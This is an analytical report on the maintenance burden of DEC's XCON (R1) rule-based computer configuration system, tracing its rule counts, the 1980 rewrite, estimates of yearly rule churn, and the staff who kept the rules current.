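# Rule churn and maintenance cost in DEC's XCON configuration system

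## What XCON did and how its rules worked

XCON was a rule-based program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, used from 1980 to turn customers' orders into complete, buildable computer configurations. This report examines how much work it took to keep XCON's rules correct as DEC's products changed, and what that suggests for the formal specifications people now write to tell AI agents what to achieve or avoid.

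XCON grew out of R1, a research program that John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began in December 1978. Its rules were if-then statements. When a rule's conditions matched the current state of the problem, its actions could change that state. The number of rules grew from about 250 in 1979 to more than 10,000 in 1988, and roughly half of them changed each year.

### DEC's configuration problem

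Most computer makers of the time sold standard systems with a few options. DEC sold processors with a long list of options and let customers combine them, so most of its systems were one of a kind, as McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* (1981), and each posed its own configuration problem. For the VAX-11/780, the machine on which the project started, DEC supported about 420 components: cabinets, power supplies, disk and tape drives, controllers, cables and so on. A typical system contained about 90. (Later accounts sometimes give a figure of 4,000 for the early program. McDermott's own count is 420, and the larger number may reflect DEC's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components.)

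Somebody had to check that each order was complete and then work out where every part went. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives an example of the small, specific constraints involved. A computer's plug-in boards sat in frames called backplanes, and the box that held them had room for five backplanes of four slots each. A nine-slot backplane could usually replace two of the smaller ones, but never the second and third, because all the boards in a backplane had to draw on the same voltage regulator, and one regulator powered the first two positions while another powered the rest.

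Customers also left out necessary parts, which were missing from about 20 percent of the orders that reached DEC's assembly plants in 1980. Other orders combined parts that would not work together, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by the DEC researcher Polit. DEC employed technical editors to catch these faults and write instructions for the technicians who assembled the machines, but the editors' work had become a bottleneck. As much as six to nine months could pass between an order and its assembly, so a missing part could go unnoticed for a long time.

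DEC had already tried to automate the job. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, count R1 as the fourth attempt. They blame the first three failures at least partly on standard programming methods, which made it hard to understand how the parts of a program interacted and to change them as the programmers learned more. McDermott gave much the same explanation. But neither work describes the failed programs, and all four writers built the newer kind of system themselves, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

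### The component database, the rules and the cycle

R1 stored facts about parts in a component database, separate from its rules for combining them. Each entry gave a part's name and, on average, eight attributes with their values. The entry for one model of RK07 disk drive recorded that it ran on 120 volts at 60 hertz, stood 42 inches high, had a single port and needed an RK611 controller. Other entries described the free space in each type of cabinet. DEC had no single source for such information, and compiling the first full database took about three person-months.

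In 1980 R1 had 772 rules. Of these, 480 held knowledge about configuration, and the others did chores such as counting parts and producing the output. McDermott wrote them in OPS4, a rule language from Carnegie Mellon. A rule in OPS4 has the form

C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ → A₁, A₂, …, Aₘ

where each C is a condition and each A an action. The conditions are patterns, and the interpreter compares them with the contents of working memory, a temporary store that is empty when a run begins. R1 first put descriptions of the ordered parts there, taking attributes from the database as the rules called for them. During the run, working memory also filled up with partial configurations (this board in that slot), the results of calculations, and symbols marking the current subtask.

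The interpreter then repeated a cycle:

1. *Match.* It found every combination of a rule and a set of working-memory elements that satisfied all of the rule's conditions. Such a combination is called an instantiation.
2. *Select.* It chose one instantiation.
3. *Act.* It carried out that rule's actions, which added, altered or deleted elements in working memory. At this point the rule is said to fire.

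Each firing changed working memory and so changed which rules matched next. The run ended when no rule matched or when an action stopped it. In McDermott's sample of 20 orders, each order took an average of 1,056 rule firings and about two and a half minutes of computer time.

On almost every cycle several rules matched at once. Often it didn't matter which one fired. When it did, R1 relied on OPS4's preference for the special case. If one instantiation used all the elements of another and some additional ones, the interpreter selected the one with more elements. For example, in the subtask of assigning power supplies, a general rule put an available power supply into the cabinet for any module on the computer's main bus. A narrower rule covered one type of module, the unibus adaptor, which also needed a regulator called the H7101. When both rules matched, the narrower one fired and installed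 the regulator as well as the power supply. McDermott could therefore add an exception as a new rule without changing the general rule.

OPS4 did not order the rules and considered all of them on every cycle. McDermott imposed an order by grouping the rules by subtask. R1 had 84 configuration subtasks, with about eight rules each, in six stages: checking the order, filling the processor cabinets, filling the expansion cabinets, assigning panels, laying out the floor and choosing cables. Every configuration rule included two conditions that together allowed it to fire only while its own subtask was the most recent active one. The rule for leaving a subtask had only those two conditions, which made it the most general rule in its group, and it fired only when no other rule in the group could.

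During 1980 McDermott and three colleagues rewrote the program in OPS5, the successor to OPS4. An OPS4 condition was a list of constants and variables. In OPS5 a condition could name the attributes it tested and ignore the rest, so the program could fetch a part's description once and keep it as a single element. This eliminated about 50 rules that had gone back to the database for further details. It also made the rules easier to read. People who did not know OPS4 well had needed someone to translate its rules for them.

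### Why R1 rarely had to search

Programs for tasks with many constraints usually search. They build part of a solution, test it, and go back when it fails. McDermott had expected R1 to search too, but it hardly ever went back. Blind search would have been hopeless, because each of about 1,000 steps had on average three possible ways forward. McDermott called R1's method Match and set out two conditions under which it works. The information at hand at every step must be enough to pick an acceptable next step, and there must be some order of decisions in which each decision affects only what is still undecided.

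The grouping by subtask set that order. For instance, R1 assigned boxes to cabinets before placing any boards in the boxes, because the rules for placing a board needed its distance along the unibus, the shared connection for many of the peripheral devices.

Putting boards on the unibus was the one task that required search. The boards had an ideal sequence but also had to fit within limited space and power, and no known method solves that kind of packing problem without some search. R1 tried the ideal sequence first if there seemed to be room for it, then a slightly relaxed one, then a looser one, and if all of these failed, it added another box to the order. One attempt was enough for 18 of the 20 sample orders, and the other two took three attempts each.

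Working without search took little computation, but it also affected maintenance. Since R1 did not need to re-examine a finished subtask, the 1980 rewrite dropped about 100 rules that only tested whether a goal had been reached. The result then depended on each rule being correct when it fired. If a rule no longer fitted DEC's products, its error could pass straight into the diagrams, where a person would have to spot it.

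### One rule in full

DEC's staff published an English translation of one of XCON's later rules in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (Barker and O'Connor, 1989). The University of Auckland's course notes, *Configuring the Computer System*, reproduce it with its comments. The rule, which covers mounting an RL02 disk drive in a cabinet, has 14 conditions and five actions. The average configuration rule in R1 in 1980 had between seven and eight conditions and between three and four actions, but one published example doesn't show how large the average rule was in 1989.

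The right-hand column below sorts the conditions into those that test facts about products, those that delay the rule until the right point in the work, and those that name particular models. DEC itself did not sort the conditions by kind.

| Condition | What must hold | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The current step is mounting options in containers | Order of work |
| 2 | The computer is not a VAX-11/780, 11/782, 11/785, 8600 or 8650 | Named models |
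| 3 | No drive on the IDC bus (another type of connection) still awaits a place | Order of work |
| 4 | An RL02 drive awaits a place, must go inside a cabinet, has a controller on the unibus and is the first drive assigned | Named model, product facts, order of work |
| 5 | No waiting RL02 has a controller closer to the processor | Order of work, named model |
| 6 | The drive needs a cable to a controller | Product fact |
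| 7 | The drive has no connection to anything yet | Order of work |
| 8 | The controller chosen earlier for the drive sits on the unibus | Product fact, order of work |
| 9 | The controller needs a type and quantity of cable that suits the drive | Product fact |
| 10 | The controller has no connection to any drive yet | Order of work |
| 11 | The unibus cabinets have no disk space left | Order of work |
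| 12 | There is a capacity description for a disk cabinet other than the H9643 | Named model, product fact |
| 13 | A disk cabinet is still waiting for use | Order of work |
| 14 | The top space in the cabinet is free | Product fact, order of work |

When all 14 conditions hold, the rule marks the drive as configured and the top space as occupied. It records the drive's place in the cabinet and its connection to the controller, and creates labels for the output diagrams. Other rules work out the cable length and pick the exact part.

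A new product would most obviously cause errors in the conditions that name specific models, and it could do so in opposite ways. Condition 2 is a list of exclusions. If DEC had introduced another VAX that mounted its disks the way the 11/780 did, the rule would have wrongly applied to it by default until somebody added its name to the list. Condition 12 would have had the same problem with a new cabinet that shared the H9643's peculiarity. Condition 4, however, matches only the RL02. A new drive that needed the same treatment would never have matched, so this rule would have left it without a place until a maintainer widened the condition or wrote a parallel rule.

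Facts about products can also become outdated in less visible ways. Condition 14 requires the top space because the RL02 has a removable disk, but only the comment beside the rule gives that reason. A maintainer who extended the rule to a sealed drive would keep a restriction that no longer had a purpose, and nothing in the conditions would show this. The conditions about the order of work depend on what other rules have already done, so they mostly stay true when a product changes.

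Not every rule named specific models. One of R1's rules, which assigned a disk drive to a massbus (a connection for fast disks and tapes), referred only to "a single port disk drive". For that rule, a new single-port drive was just another entry in the component database. The work that a new product caused therefore depended a good deal on whether existing attributes could describe what was new about it. McDermott reported that when R1 went into regular use in 1980, DEC set up procedures to control both new database entries and the rule changes that new products would bring.

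### Getting knowledge in and keeping it true

Writing the rules in the first place was hard for a different reason. It is difficult to draw out what experts know and encode it in a program, a problem that researchers on expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge to a narrow task) call the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

After five or six days of instruction and repeated readings of two manuals, McDermott had a version of R1 that could configure simple orders. The experts readily described their work in the form "do this, unless that", and when McDermott pressed them for the exceptions, they assured him that they had left nothing out. Then they saw what the program did with real orders and asked how it could have done that. Most of the missing conditions seemed obvious once an expert had explained them, but the experts recalled them only when they saw a mistake.

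There were many such exceptions. R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task, and in the 20 sample orders about a third of its rules fired every time while another third never fired. The experts could also be wrong about the limits of their own knowledge. For two subtasks they insisted that they had described everything relevant, so McDermott coded these as fixed procedures, but he later had to replace them with rules.

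Correcting a mistake was easy by comparison. McDermott found the offending rule, asked the expert what should have happened and how to recognize such cases, then copied the rule and added a condition to the copy. Sometimes the program also needed new rules to gather the information the condition tested. In DEC's formal trial in late 1979, six experts checked R1's output for 50 orders and found 12 errors, all simple to fix. McDermott concluded that refining and extending a rule-based system was "quite easy".

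That conclusion rests on less than a year's work on one model of computer, with McDermott writing most of the rules. It concerns the bottleneck of finding existing knowledge that the program lacked. Keeping the rules accurate is a separate task, which would remain even if the experts had told McDermott everything on the first day, because DEC kept changing the computers that the rules described. Technicians would find the two problems hard to tell apart, since an exception that nobody mentioned and an outdated rule both produce a wrong configuration. But errors from missing knowledge should become rarer as the program processes more orders, while errors from outdated rules return with every new product.

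Polit also separates knowledge acquisition from the maintenance that follows it in describing how DEC built expert systems. Polit says maintenance, which includes extending and refining the system as well as keeping it running, is probably the largest cost of all, but gives no figures. By 1986 XCON had about 3,500 rules, and Bobrow and colleagues reported that it was still expensive to maintain, even though putting the knowledge into rules was supposed to have made it easier to manage. They thought the expense was well worth it for what XCON saved DEC.

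## How the rule base grew from 250 rules to 10,000

The published counts of XCON's rules run from about 250 in April 1979 to 10,129 in September 1988. McDermott recorded most of the early ones. The 1982 and November 1983 counts come from *R1 Revisited*, a 1984 article by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC, as reported in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a chapter in an online history of AI. The 1987 count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The September 1988 count comes from the University of Auckland's course notes, which use Barker and O'Connor's article as their source on XCON.

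| Date | Rules | Entries in the component database | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | fewer than 100 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | about 750 | 420 | McDermott |
| April 1980 | 772 | 420 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | about 500 | | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | | McDermott |
| About 1981 | about 1,000 | | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | | KubeDojo |
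| 1983 | 2,500 | | Polit |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | 5,500 | KubeDojo |
| 1986 | about 3,500 | | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | | University of Auckland |

In a conference paper, McDermott wrote that R1 had 772 rules in June 1980, but a year later he gave about 500 for the same month. Both figures can be right, because the first is for the old program in OPS4 and the second is for its replacement in OPS5.

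Polit says the program grew from 750 rules to 1,000 and then to 2,500, omitting the drop to 500. The 2,500 is probably a count from early 1983 or a little before, which would explain why it is lower than the 3,300 of November 1983. Polit's article appeared in a Winter 1985 issue, but it is the edited text of a 1983 talk. At the time Polit was describing, XCON configured all the VAX-11 systems that DEC built in the United States and only some orders for other machines, whereas by November 1983 it could configure every system that DEC sold in significant volume. Wikipedia's article on XCON also gives 2,500, which is far too small for the program's final size.

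The 3,500 rules that Bobrow and colleagues reported in 1986 fit less well with the other counts. If that figure was current, XCON gained only about 200 rules in more than two years and then roughly 2,700 in about a year. They more likely used a figure from early 1984.

Without that figure, growth was fairly even from June 1980 to 1987, at roughly 60 to 80 rules a month. The percentage growth rate fell from 70 percent in the second half of 1980 alone to about 19 percent a year between November 1983 and the middle of 1987. These are net figures, so replacing an old rule with a new one did not change the count.

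The counts also include many rules that had little to do with computers. McDermott sorted the 772 rules of April 1980 and found that 106 produced the output, 84 closed finished subtasks, 54 counted things and 48 set up empty data structures. The other 480 were about configuration. Only 156 of those placed or connected parts, while 127 dealt with parts missing from the order. The rest started new subtasks, fetched descriptions from the database or did calculations.

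### Special cases

In April 1979 R1 could configure simple orders. From its mistakes on harder ones, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed and that adding the rest would take four or five months. The time estimate was right, but by September the number of rules had tripled rather than doubled.

R1 needed 500 rules on top of the original 250, which led McDermott to conclude that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Some of the new rules covered parts with more complicated relationships, within subtasks that R1 could already perform for simple systems. Others covered types of parts that R1 could not previously configure. The component database grew from fewer than 100 entries to 420 in the same months. An unfamiliar type of part isn't really an exception, so the two-to-one ratio probably overstates how much of the work consisted of exceptions.

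True exceptions did multiply the rules, however. The general rule for installing power supplies had a companion rule that added a power supply to the order if the customer had left it out. The narrower rule for the unibus adaptor also needed a companion, to add a regulator when none was available, so this one part increased the number of rules from two to four.

When McDermott discussed a mistake with one of the experts, he usually came away with one rule to correct it and several others for related situations the expert had thought of.

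The way R1 worked also added rules. McDermott counted 666 rules across the six stages of the task, excluding the output rules. Of these, 256 were for filling the expansion cabinets, which included the difficult job of placing boards on the unibus. Another 196 were for checking the order, because R1 looked for problems before building anything. DEC's human configurers tended to assume an order was sound until they ran into trouble, which saved them a step on good orders but could force them to redo work on bad ones.

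### The rewrite of 1980

The rewrite in OPS5 began as a change of language. McDermott estimated that a simple translation would have taken a few weeks, but he and his colleagues Brigham Bell, Barbara Chessler and Tom Cooper spent about four person-months reorganizing the program.

R1 had come to contain a great deal of knowledge that it was not originally designed to hold. Some rules duplicated others. In places the program used many narrow rules where one general rule would do, and it sometimes did easy things in a roundabout way. McDermott hoped that a thorough rewrite would make the knowledge in R1 clearer, and so make the program easier to maintain and extend.

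| Change | Rules |
|---|---|
| OPS4 version | about 750 |
| Tests of whether a subtask had reached its goal | −100 |
| Repeated visits to the component database | −50 |
| Redundant, overly narrow or roundabout rules | −150 |
| New capabilities | +25 |
| Replacements for two fixed procedures | +25 |
| OPS5 version | about 500 |

The goal tests were easy to remove. McDermott had already admitted in a footnote in April 1980 that one general rule could replace the 84 rules that closed finished subtasks. R1 had another 16 subtasks for printing its output. If each of those also had a closing rule, that would explain the figure of about 100.

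Half of the 300 deleted rules were for goal tests and repeated database visits, which were overhead from the old language and design. The other 150 had accumulated as McDermott added knowledge, and the group removed them by merging rules, finding generalizations and simplifying the program's strategies. The new version also included the two subtasks that McDermott had first coded as fixed procedures in the programming language LISP.

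The time the rewrite took and the size of the result surprised McDermott. He concluded that a program like R1 has to grow piece by piece, as experts notice its mistakes. But someone who adds one piece at a time can't yet see which general rule would cover later pieces, so the rule base becomes "convoluted" and harder to understand. Once the programmers have most of the knowledge, they can rewrite the program with a more complete picture of the task. McDermott did not know how many times R1 would need to be rewritten, but he thought once would probably not be enough.

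The new version could do slightly more with a third fewer rules, which is good evidence that the old rule base contained a lot of redundancy. It is weaker evidence that the new version was easier to maintain, because McDermott counted rules and did not measure how long people took to understand or change them. OPS5 also made individual rules more readable, so translating the old rules directly would have produced some of the improvement. Replacing several narrow rules with a general one can also create work, because a maintainer may have to split the rule again when a new product doesn't fit it.

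McDermott was right about further rewrites. By 1987 XCON still performed well, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language called RIME.

### New functions and reported errors

By December 1980 R1 was already larger than it had been before the rewrite. McDermott accounts for the growth since June in round numbers:

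500 + 50 (two-pass configuring) + 100 (customer-specific constraints) + 100 (floor layout) + 100 (missing knowledge) = 850

McDermott was shocked to find that R1 needed to configure incomplete orders twice. R1 had always added any parts that an order lacked, which was one of the main reasons for building it. In July 1980 a manager at one of DEC's assembly plants complained that this made the program less useful. When a plant received an incomplete order, it assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the parts it had not used as spares. R1's diagrams showed a complete system that the plant was not going to build. McDermott and two others therefore changed the program to configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the parts that depended on something missing. The work took less than one person-month.

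The customer-specific constraints concerned large purchases. R1's ordinary rules were written for typical use, because DEC's plants seldom knew what a customer wanted a computer for. But a group at DEC wrote special configuration guidelines for some customers who ordered many nearly identical systems. R1 could not apply these guidelines until programmers at Carnegie Mellon added rules for them in October and November 1980.

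Floor layout was a known weakness from the start. R1 placed the cabinets and free-standing devices in a straight line, as if the room had unlimited length, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. The assembly plants had no information about customers' rooms, but the sales offices did, and DEC was planning to let those offices use the program. Two programmers spent about three months on rules that searched for a layout to suit the actual room and the customer's wishes.

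The last 100 rules filled gaps that DEC's plants had exposed by reporting problems with R1's output.

In these six months, 250 of the 350 additional rules enabled R1 to do something new, and about 100 improved what it already did. McDermott lists no rules for changes in DEC's products or for the VAX-11/750, although two DEC employees extended R1 to that computer in October 1980. The rules for the 750 may be among the 100 for missing knowledge, or there may have been too few to show up in the rounded figures, since the 750 and the 780 shared many constraints.

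McDermott was impressed by how easily programmers could add unplanned functions to R1. They added two-pass configuring and the customer-specific constraints with almost no change to the existing rules. The rules for the constraints detected when a customer's requirement was relevant and altered working memory to satisfy it, and the ordinary rules then ran as before. This ease of addition also helps to explain the clutter that the rewrite had just removed, because programmers who can add a function without touching the old rules have little reason to check whether any have become redundant.

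The larger rule base did not make R1 noticeably slower, because the time OPS4 needed for each cycle was essentially independent of the number of rules. The average order took 2.5 minutes of computer time in late 1979 and about 15 minutes in August 1980 because orders had become more complex, about a fifth of them now needed a second pass, and DEC had moved the program from a PDP-10 to a VAX, on which it ran three times slower.

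### New computers

McDermott's accounting stops at the end of 1980. The rule base then grew as DEC extended XCON to more of its computers. KubeDojo dates the addition of the VAX-11/750 to March 1981, five months later than McDermott does, perhaps because regular use began later than the programming. The VAX-11/730 and the PDP-11/23+ followed in 1982. By November 1983, XCON covered all of DEC's systems with significant sales and had nearly four times as many rules as in December 1980.

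McDermott had expected the PDP-11 line to need more rules than the VAX, because the PDP-11 had many more components and the constraints on combining them were less specific. Looking back, he was relieved that the project had not begun with the PDP-11. If it had, he thought, DEC would probably never have adopted R1.

The component database grew much faster than the rule base. In September 1979 R1 had almost two rules for every database entry, but by November 1983 XCON had five entries for every three rules. The comparison is rough, since 180 of the 420 early entries were bundles of other parts, but it suggests that many new parts needed only a database entry and could use existing rules. A new computer could also share rules with an older one, as the VAX-11/750 did.

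New products may also explain some of the jump from 6,200 rules in 1987 to 10,129 in September 1988, but the pace is suspicious. XCON would have had to gain about 200 rules a month even if the earlier count dates from the start of 1987, and nearly 300 if it dates from July. Either rate is around three or four times the average of the previous six years.

The 1988 total may include rules written in RIME. DEC was still working on the RIME version in 1987, but the sample rule in the University of Auckland's notes is in a language developed from OPS5, which fits RIME. This suggests that at least part of XCON was in RIME by the time Barker and O'Connor wrote about it, but the notes do not break down the total by language.

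If the total does include RIME rules, it can't be compared directly with the 6,200. A rewrite can change the number of rules without changing the program's knowledge, as the 1980 rewrite did, and a count that included both old rules and their replacements would exaggerate the growth. The 6,200 is therefore the safer basis for calculating how many rules DEC changed in a year, especially since Soloway and colleagues estimated the yearly change for that same rule base.

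## What it means that half the rules changed each year

### Where the figure comes from

The claim that half of XCON's rules changed each year comes from Soloway and colleagues, who wrote in 1987 that "approximately 50%" of its 6,200 rules "change every year". They make the claim in one sentence of their abstract and do not explain there what counted as a change, which years they meant or where the number came from.

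A slightly different version appeared in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), by Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a program called PROSE to configure AT&T's telephone equipment. They report that DEC "has estimated" that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's "product knowledge" changed each year. They cite Bachant (1988), whose chapter *RIME* describes DEC's new method of writing rules. Judith Bachant also co-wrote the 1987 paper with two others, so both versions probably come from the same people at DEC, and the later one does little to confirm the earlier.

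No definition of a change or log of edits has come to light for either version. The round numbers and the word "estimated" suggest that somebody at DEC judged the rate without counting. Counting is possible in principle, as *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) draws on several years of logs from Pacific Knowledge Systems, whose customers added rules while using its software. Soloway and colleagues were assessing a replacement for XCON's rule language, and Wright and colleagues were presenting an alternative to rules like XCON's, so both groups had a reason to quote a striking rate of change. However, Bachant was well placed to know the real rate, and nothing in the record contradicts the estimate.

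Later papers that repeat the claim add no evidence for it. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) takes the figure of 6,200 rules from the 1987 paper but says only that a large portion of them needed frequent changes.

### Rules and product knowledge

Changing half of the rules could mean changing much more or much less than half of the product knowledge. In 1980 McDermott divided what a configurer must know into component information, which came to more than 3,300 facts, and constraint knowledge, which was in the rules. Only 480 of the 772 rules dealt with configuration, and the rest were for routine tasks.

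"Product knowledge" might mean the configuration rules alone. By the 1980 counts, changing 40 to 50 percent of them in a year would affect 192 to 240 rules, or 25 to 31 percent of the whole rule base if the chore rules never changed. For half of all 772 rules to change while the chore rules stayed the same, 80 percent of the configuration rules would have to change.

The phrase might also cover changes to the component database. In 1980 the database held about seven facts for every configuration rule, so DEC could have changed half of the combined rules and facts without editing any rules.

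Wright and colleagues use the figure in a third way, comparing it with the pace at which some of AT&T's own products changed. On that reading, it measures drift in the system's environment, and the resulting work on the rules would depend on how they referred to products.

The context favours the narrowest reading. Wright and colleagues give the estimate while explaining how hard it was to keep XCON's rules up to date, and in the next few lines they attribute the expense to both the rate of change and the number of rules. They were probably restating DEC's estimate for rules more loosely. DEC's figure of 50 percent of 6,200 rules is better for calculations because it at least has a clear denominator.

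### A definition of churn

Maintainers can add rules, edit them or delete them. To measure churn, start with the rules in use at the beginning of a year:

churn = (rules edited at least once + rules deleted) ÷ rules at the start of the year

A rule counts as edited if a maintainer altered what any of its conditions tests or what any of its actions does. A new rule does not count, because it was not there to be changed. It belongs to growth, which is a net figure:

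growth = rules added − rules deleted

Gross change is the total of additions, edits and deletions.

These measures gave different results in 1980. By McDermott's figures, R1 grew from about 750 rules to about 850 that year, a net gain of 100. Programmers deleted about 300 rules and added about 400, so the gross change was at least 700. Churn was at least 40 percent, since 300 of the original 750 rules disappeared. Most of that churn came from the rewrite, which made the rule base smaller. The 350 rules added after the rewrite were almost entirely growth.

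The 450 or so rules that survived the rewrite were also translated from OPS4 to OPS5, so counting every rule whose text changed would give a churn of 100 percent for the year. The definition above excludes translations that do not change a rule's meaning.

Soloway and colleagues may have used a different definition, and the main uncertainty is whether they counted new rules as changed. XCON had grown by an average of roughly 800 to 1,000 rules a year since 1983. If the 3,100 changed rules included that year's additions, DEC edited or deleted at most 2,100 to 2,300 of its existing rules, or a little over 40 percent.

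### Why the rules changed

The 50 percent figure does not separate the different reasons DEC's programmers had for changing a rule. A new product could make a rule out of date, or the rule could have been wrong from the start. The programmers might also want the program to do something new, or want to simplify rules that had become hard to follow.

Polit wrote that DEC continually modified XCON to accommodate new options, which suggests that products caused much of the work, but gave no share. The nearest thing to a breakdown comes from the problem reports of 1980. From May to December, the staff who supervised R1 at DEC's plants filed reports on about 40 percent of orders. An engineer then sorted the reports into five classes, which McDermott says were about equal in size:

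- a wrong description in the component database
- an incorrect rule
- missing configuration knowledge
- an error in the data that somebody had entered
- a mistake by the person who filed the report

In two of the five classes, the rules needed work, so about 16 percent of orders revealed a wrong or missing rule. Another 8 percent revealed an error in the database.

This sorting does not separate product changes from old mistakes either, since both could appear as "an incorrect rule". Original mistakes should have made up a smaller share of the changes by 1987 than in R1's first year of use. If DEC edited any rules for other reasons, new products must have forced fewer than half of the rules to change each year, unless DEC was also leaving many stale rules unrepaired. Churn does not include rules that maintainers should have changed but overlooked.

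### Hard cases

The table applies the definition to some events that a maintainer might record in different ways.

| Event | Rules counted in churn | New rules | Other changes to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maintainer edits one rule five times in a year | 1 | 0 | Five separate edits |
| A maintainer narrows a rule and writes a second rule for the remaining cases | 1 | 1 | |
| A maintainer leaves a rule alone and adds an exception beside it | 0 | 1 | The old rule fires less often |
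| DEC renames a part that two rules mention | 2 | 0 | The part's database entry |
| DEC changes a fact that only the database contains | 0 | 0 | One database edit |

If a rule is edited five times in a year, counting it as one changed rule keeps churn from exceeding 100 percent but omits four of the five edits. Measuring the workload also requires the number of edits.

There are two ways to split a rule, and they affect churn differently even though the program behaves the same. McDermott usually added a narrower copy of the rule and left the original's wording alone, which adds nothing to churn. A maintainer could instead rewrite the original to exclude the exceptional cases, which adds one changed rule to the count.

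If DEC renamed a part, the number of rules to edit depended on how programmers had written them. Two of R1's published rules for assigning power supplies mention the H7101 regulator by name. If DEC had renamed the regulator, somebody would have had to edit both rules, even though the computer would still be built the same way. R1 stored the link between the RK07 disk drive and its RK611 controller in the database, so renaming the controller would have required several database edits but no change to any rule that simply looked up which controller the drive needed.

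Database changes can affect an order just as much as rule changes. The entry for the RK611 controller recorded that it drew 15 amps at 5 volts, and R1's rules limited how much power the boards in a backplane could take from one regulator. If a revised controller had drawn more current, R1 might have had to place it somewhere else, even if no rule had changed. A rule base can therefore have low churn because its environment is stable or because its programmers have moved the changeable facts into a database. Measuring the database's churn separately would distinguish the two.

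### Whether the same rules kept changing

If half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, that was 3,100 rules, or about 12 per working day in a year of about 250 working days. At 40 percent, it would be about 10 per day. The number of edits was probably higher, since a rule could change more than once. If the 50 percent rate had held since the start of 1981, when there were about 850 rules, the number changed each year would have risen from about 425 to 3,100.

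The work probably did not arrive evenly through the year. Wright and colleagues complain that the engineers who maintained PROSE had no control over when products changed, and that a configuration program is useful only if it keeps up with new products. If four product launches accounted for half of XCON's yearly changes, each launch would have required nearly 400 changes at once.

The yearly rate also does not show whether DEC kept changing the same rules. If each rule has an independent 50 percent chance of changing each year, 25 percent of the original rules (0.5 × 0.5) are untouched after two years. If the same half changes every year, 50 percent are still untouched after any number of years.

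A less extreme possibility is that half of the rules have a 90 percent chance of changing each year and the other half have a 10 percent chance, which still averages 50 percent. The table shows the share of the original rules that would remain unchanged in each case.

| Years | Changes fall at random | Half at 90 percent, half at 10 percent | The same half changes every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
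| 2 | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% | 50% |

More generally, let p be a rule's own yearly chance of changing. If p averages 0.5 across the rule base and a change in one year does not affect the chance of a change in the next, the share untouched after two years is

average of (1 − p)² = 0.25 + variance of p

The variance is zero when all rules are equally likely to change and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half always change and half never do. The untouched share can fall below 25 percent only if a rule's chance of changing depends on whether it changed the year before. For example, maintainers might change one half of the rules one year and the other half the next, leaving no rule untouched.

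If changes mostly fall in the same half of the rules each year, programmers can separate that half from the rest. They can put model names and quantities into tables, give the volatile rules to people who know the products, and write the other rules on the assumption that they will last. If changes fall at random, almost every rule will need editing within five years, often by somebody who did not write it, so all the rules have to be easy to find and understand.

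XCON was probably somewhere in between. A new disk drive gave DEC good reason to change rules that named particular drives, but little reason to change a rule for counting parts. A single percentage doesn't show how concentrated the changes were. To find out, DEC would have needed to compare copies of the rule base from the start and end of a two-year period, and to check a log for rules that were changed and then restored.

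### How a few stale rules could affect many orders

A configuration program uses many rules on each order, so even a small proportion of stale rules can cause trouble. Suppose that an order depends on 200 rules and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being stale. The chance that the order meets at least one stale rule is

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. Both inputs are illustrative. The figure of 200 is plausible for R1 in 1980, when about a third of its rules fired on every sample order, but nobody measured how many of XCON's rules were stale at any time.

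Six rules are about 0.1 percent of a rule base of 6,200. If each of DEC's 3,100 yearly changes repaired a rule that had just become stale, six stale rules would be only half a working day's backlog. A five-day backlog would leave about 1 percent of the rules stale, and 87 percent of orders would then involve at least one of them. Even a single stale rule would affect about 3 percent of orders on average.

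The calculation simplifies by assuming that rules became stale independently and that every order used a random selection of them. A new disk drive would tend to make several rules about disk drives stale at once, and orders without that drive might not use any of them. If all six stale rules concerned a part that appeared in 5 percent of orders, only those orders would be affected, whereas a single stale rule that fired on every order would affect all orders.

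An order can also trigger a stale rule and still be configured correctly. A restriction that no longer serves a purpose may only rule out a layout the customer would never have noticed, whereas a rule that assigns the wrong regulator could leave the customer with a computer that doesn't work.

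## The people and money needed to keep XCON current

For the first months of 1980, DEC had no staff of its own to maintain R1's rules. At the assembly plant, the technical editor who had configured VAX-11/780 systems by hand became the program's "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before the technicians used them. An engineer named Vaidis Mongirdas corrected wrong part descriptions in the component database, but corrections to the rules had to wait for McDermott's monthly visits to DEC.

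### The first maintenance group

DEC took several months to decide what a permanent group should do, where in the company it belonged and who should run it. By May 1980 the company had settled on a group of 12 for the first year, managed by Arnold Kraft.

| Job | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 | Running the group |
| Data collection | 3 | Extending and correcting the component database |
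| Rules | 5 | Correcting the rules and extending the program to other computers |
| Process development | 3 | Making the program easy to use in manufacturing, engineering and sales, and handling problem reports |

Seven members of the group had started by August, and the rest by December. Fewer than half of the group worked on the rules. Three people spent their time on facts about parts, and another three on how information moved between the program and the rest of DEC, a job McDermott called the least well defined.

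The group of 12 shared the work on R1 that year with programmers at Carnegie Mellon, who rewrote the program in OPS5 and added most of its new functions. According to McDermott, DEC's people could do little more than maintain the existing system until January 1981, when they took over all further development.

### Training the maintainers

Of the five people who worked on rules, some had hardly programmed before, while one, John Ulrich, knew a good deal about AI. They took three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, and could then correct and extend the rules whenever a gap appeared. The people who collected data or developed the process needed no special training.

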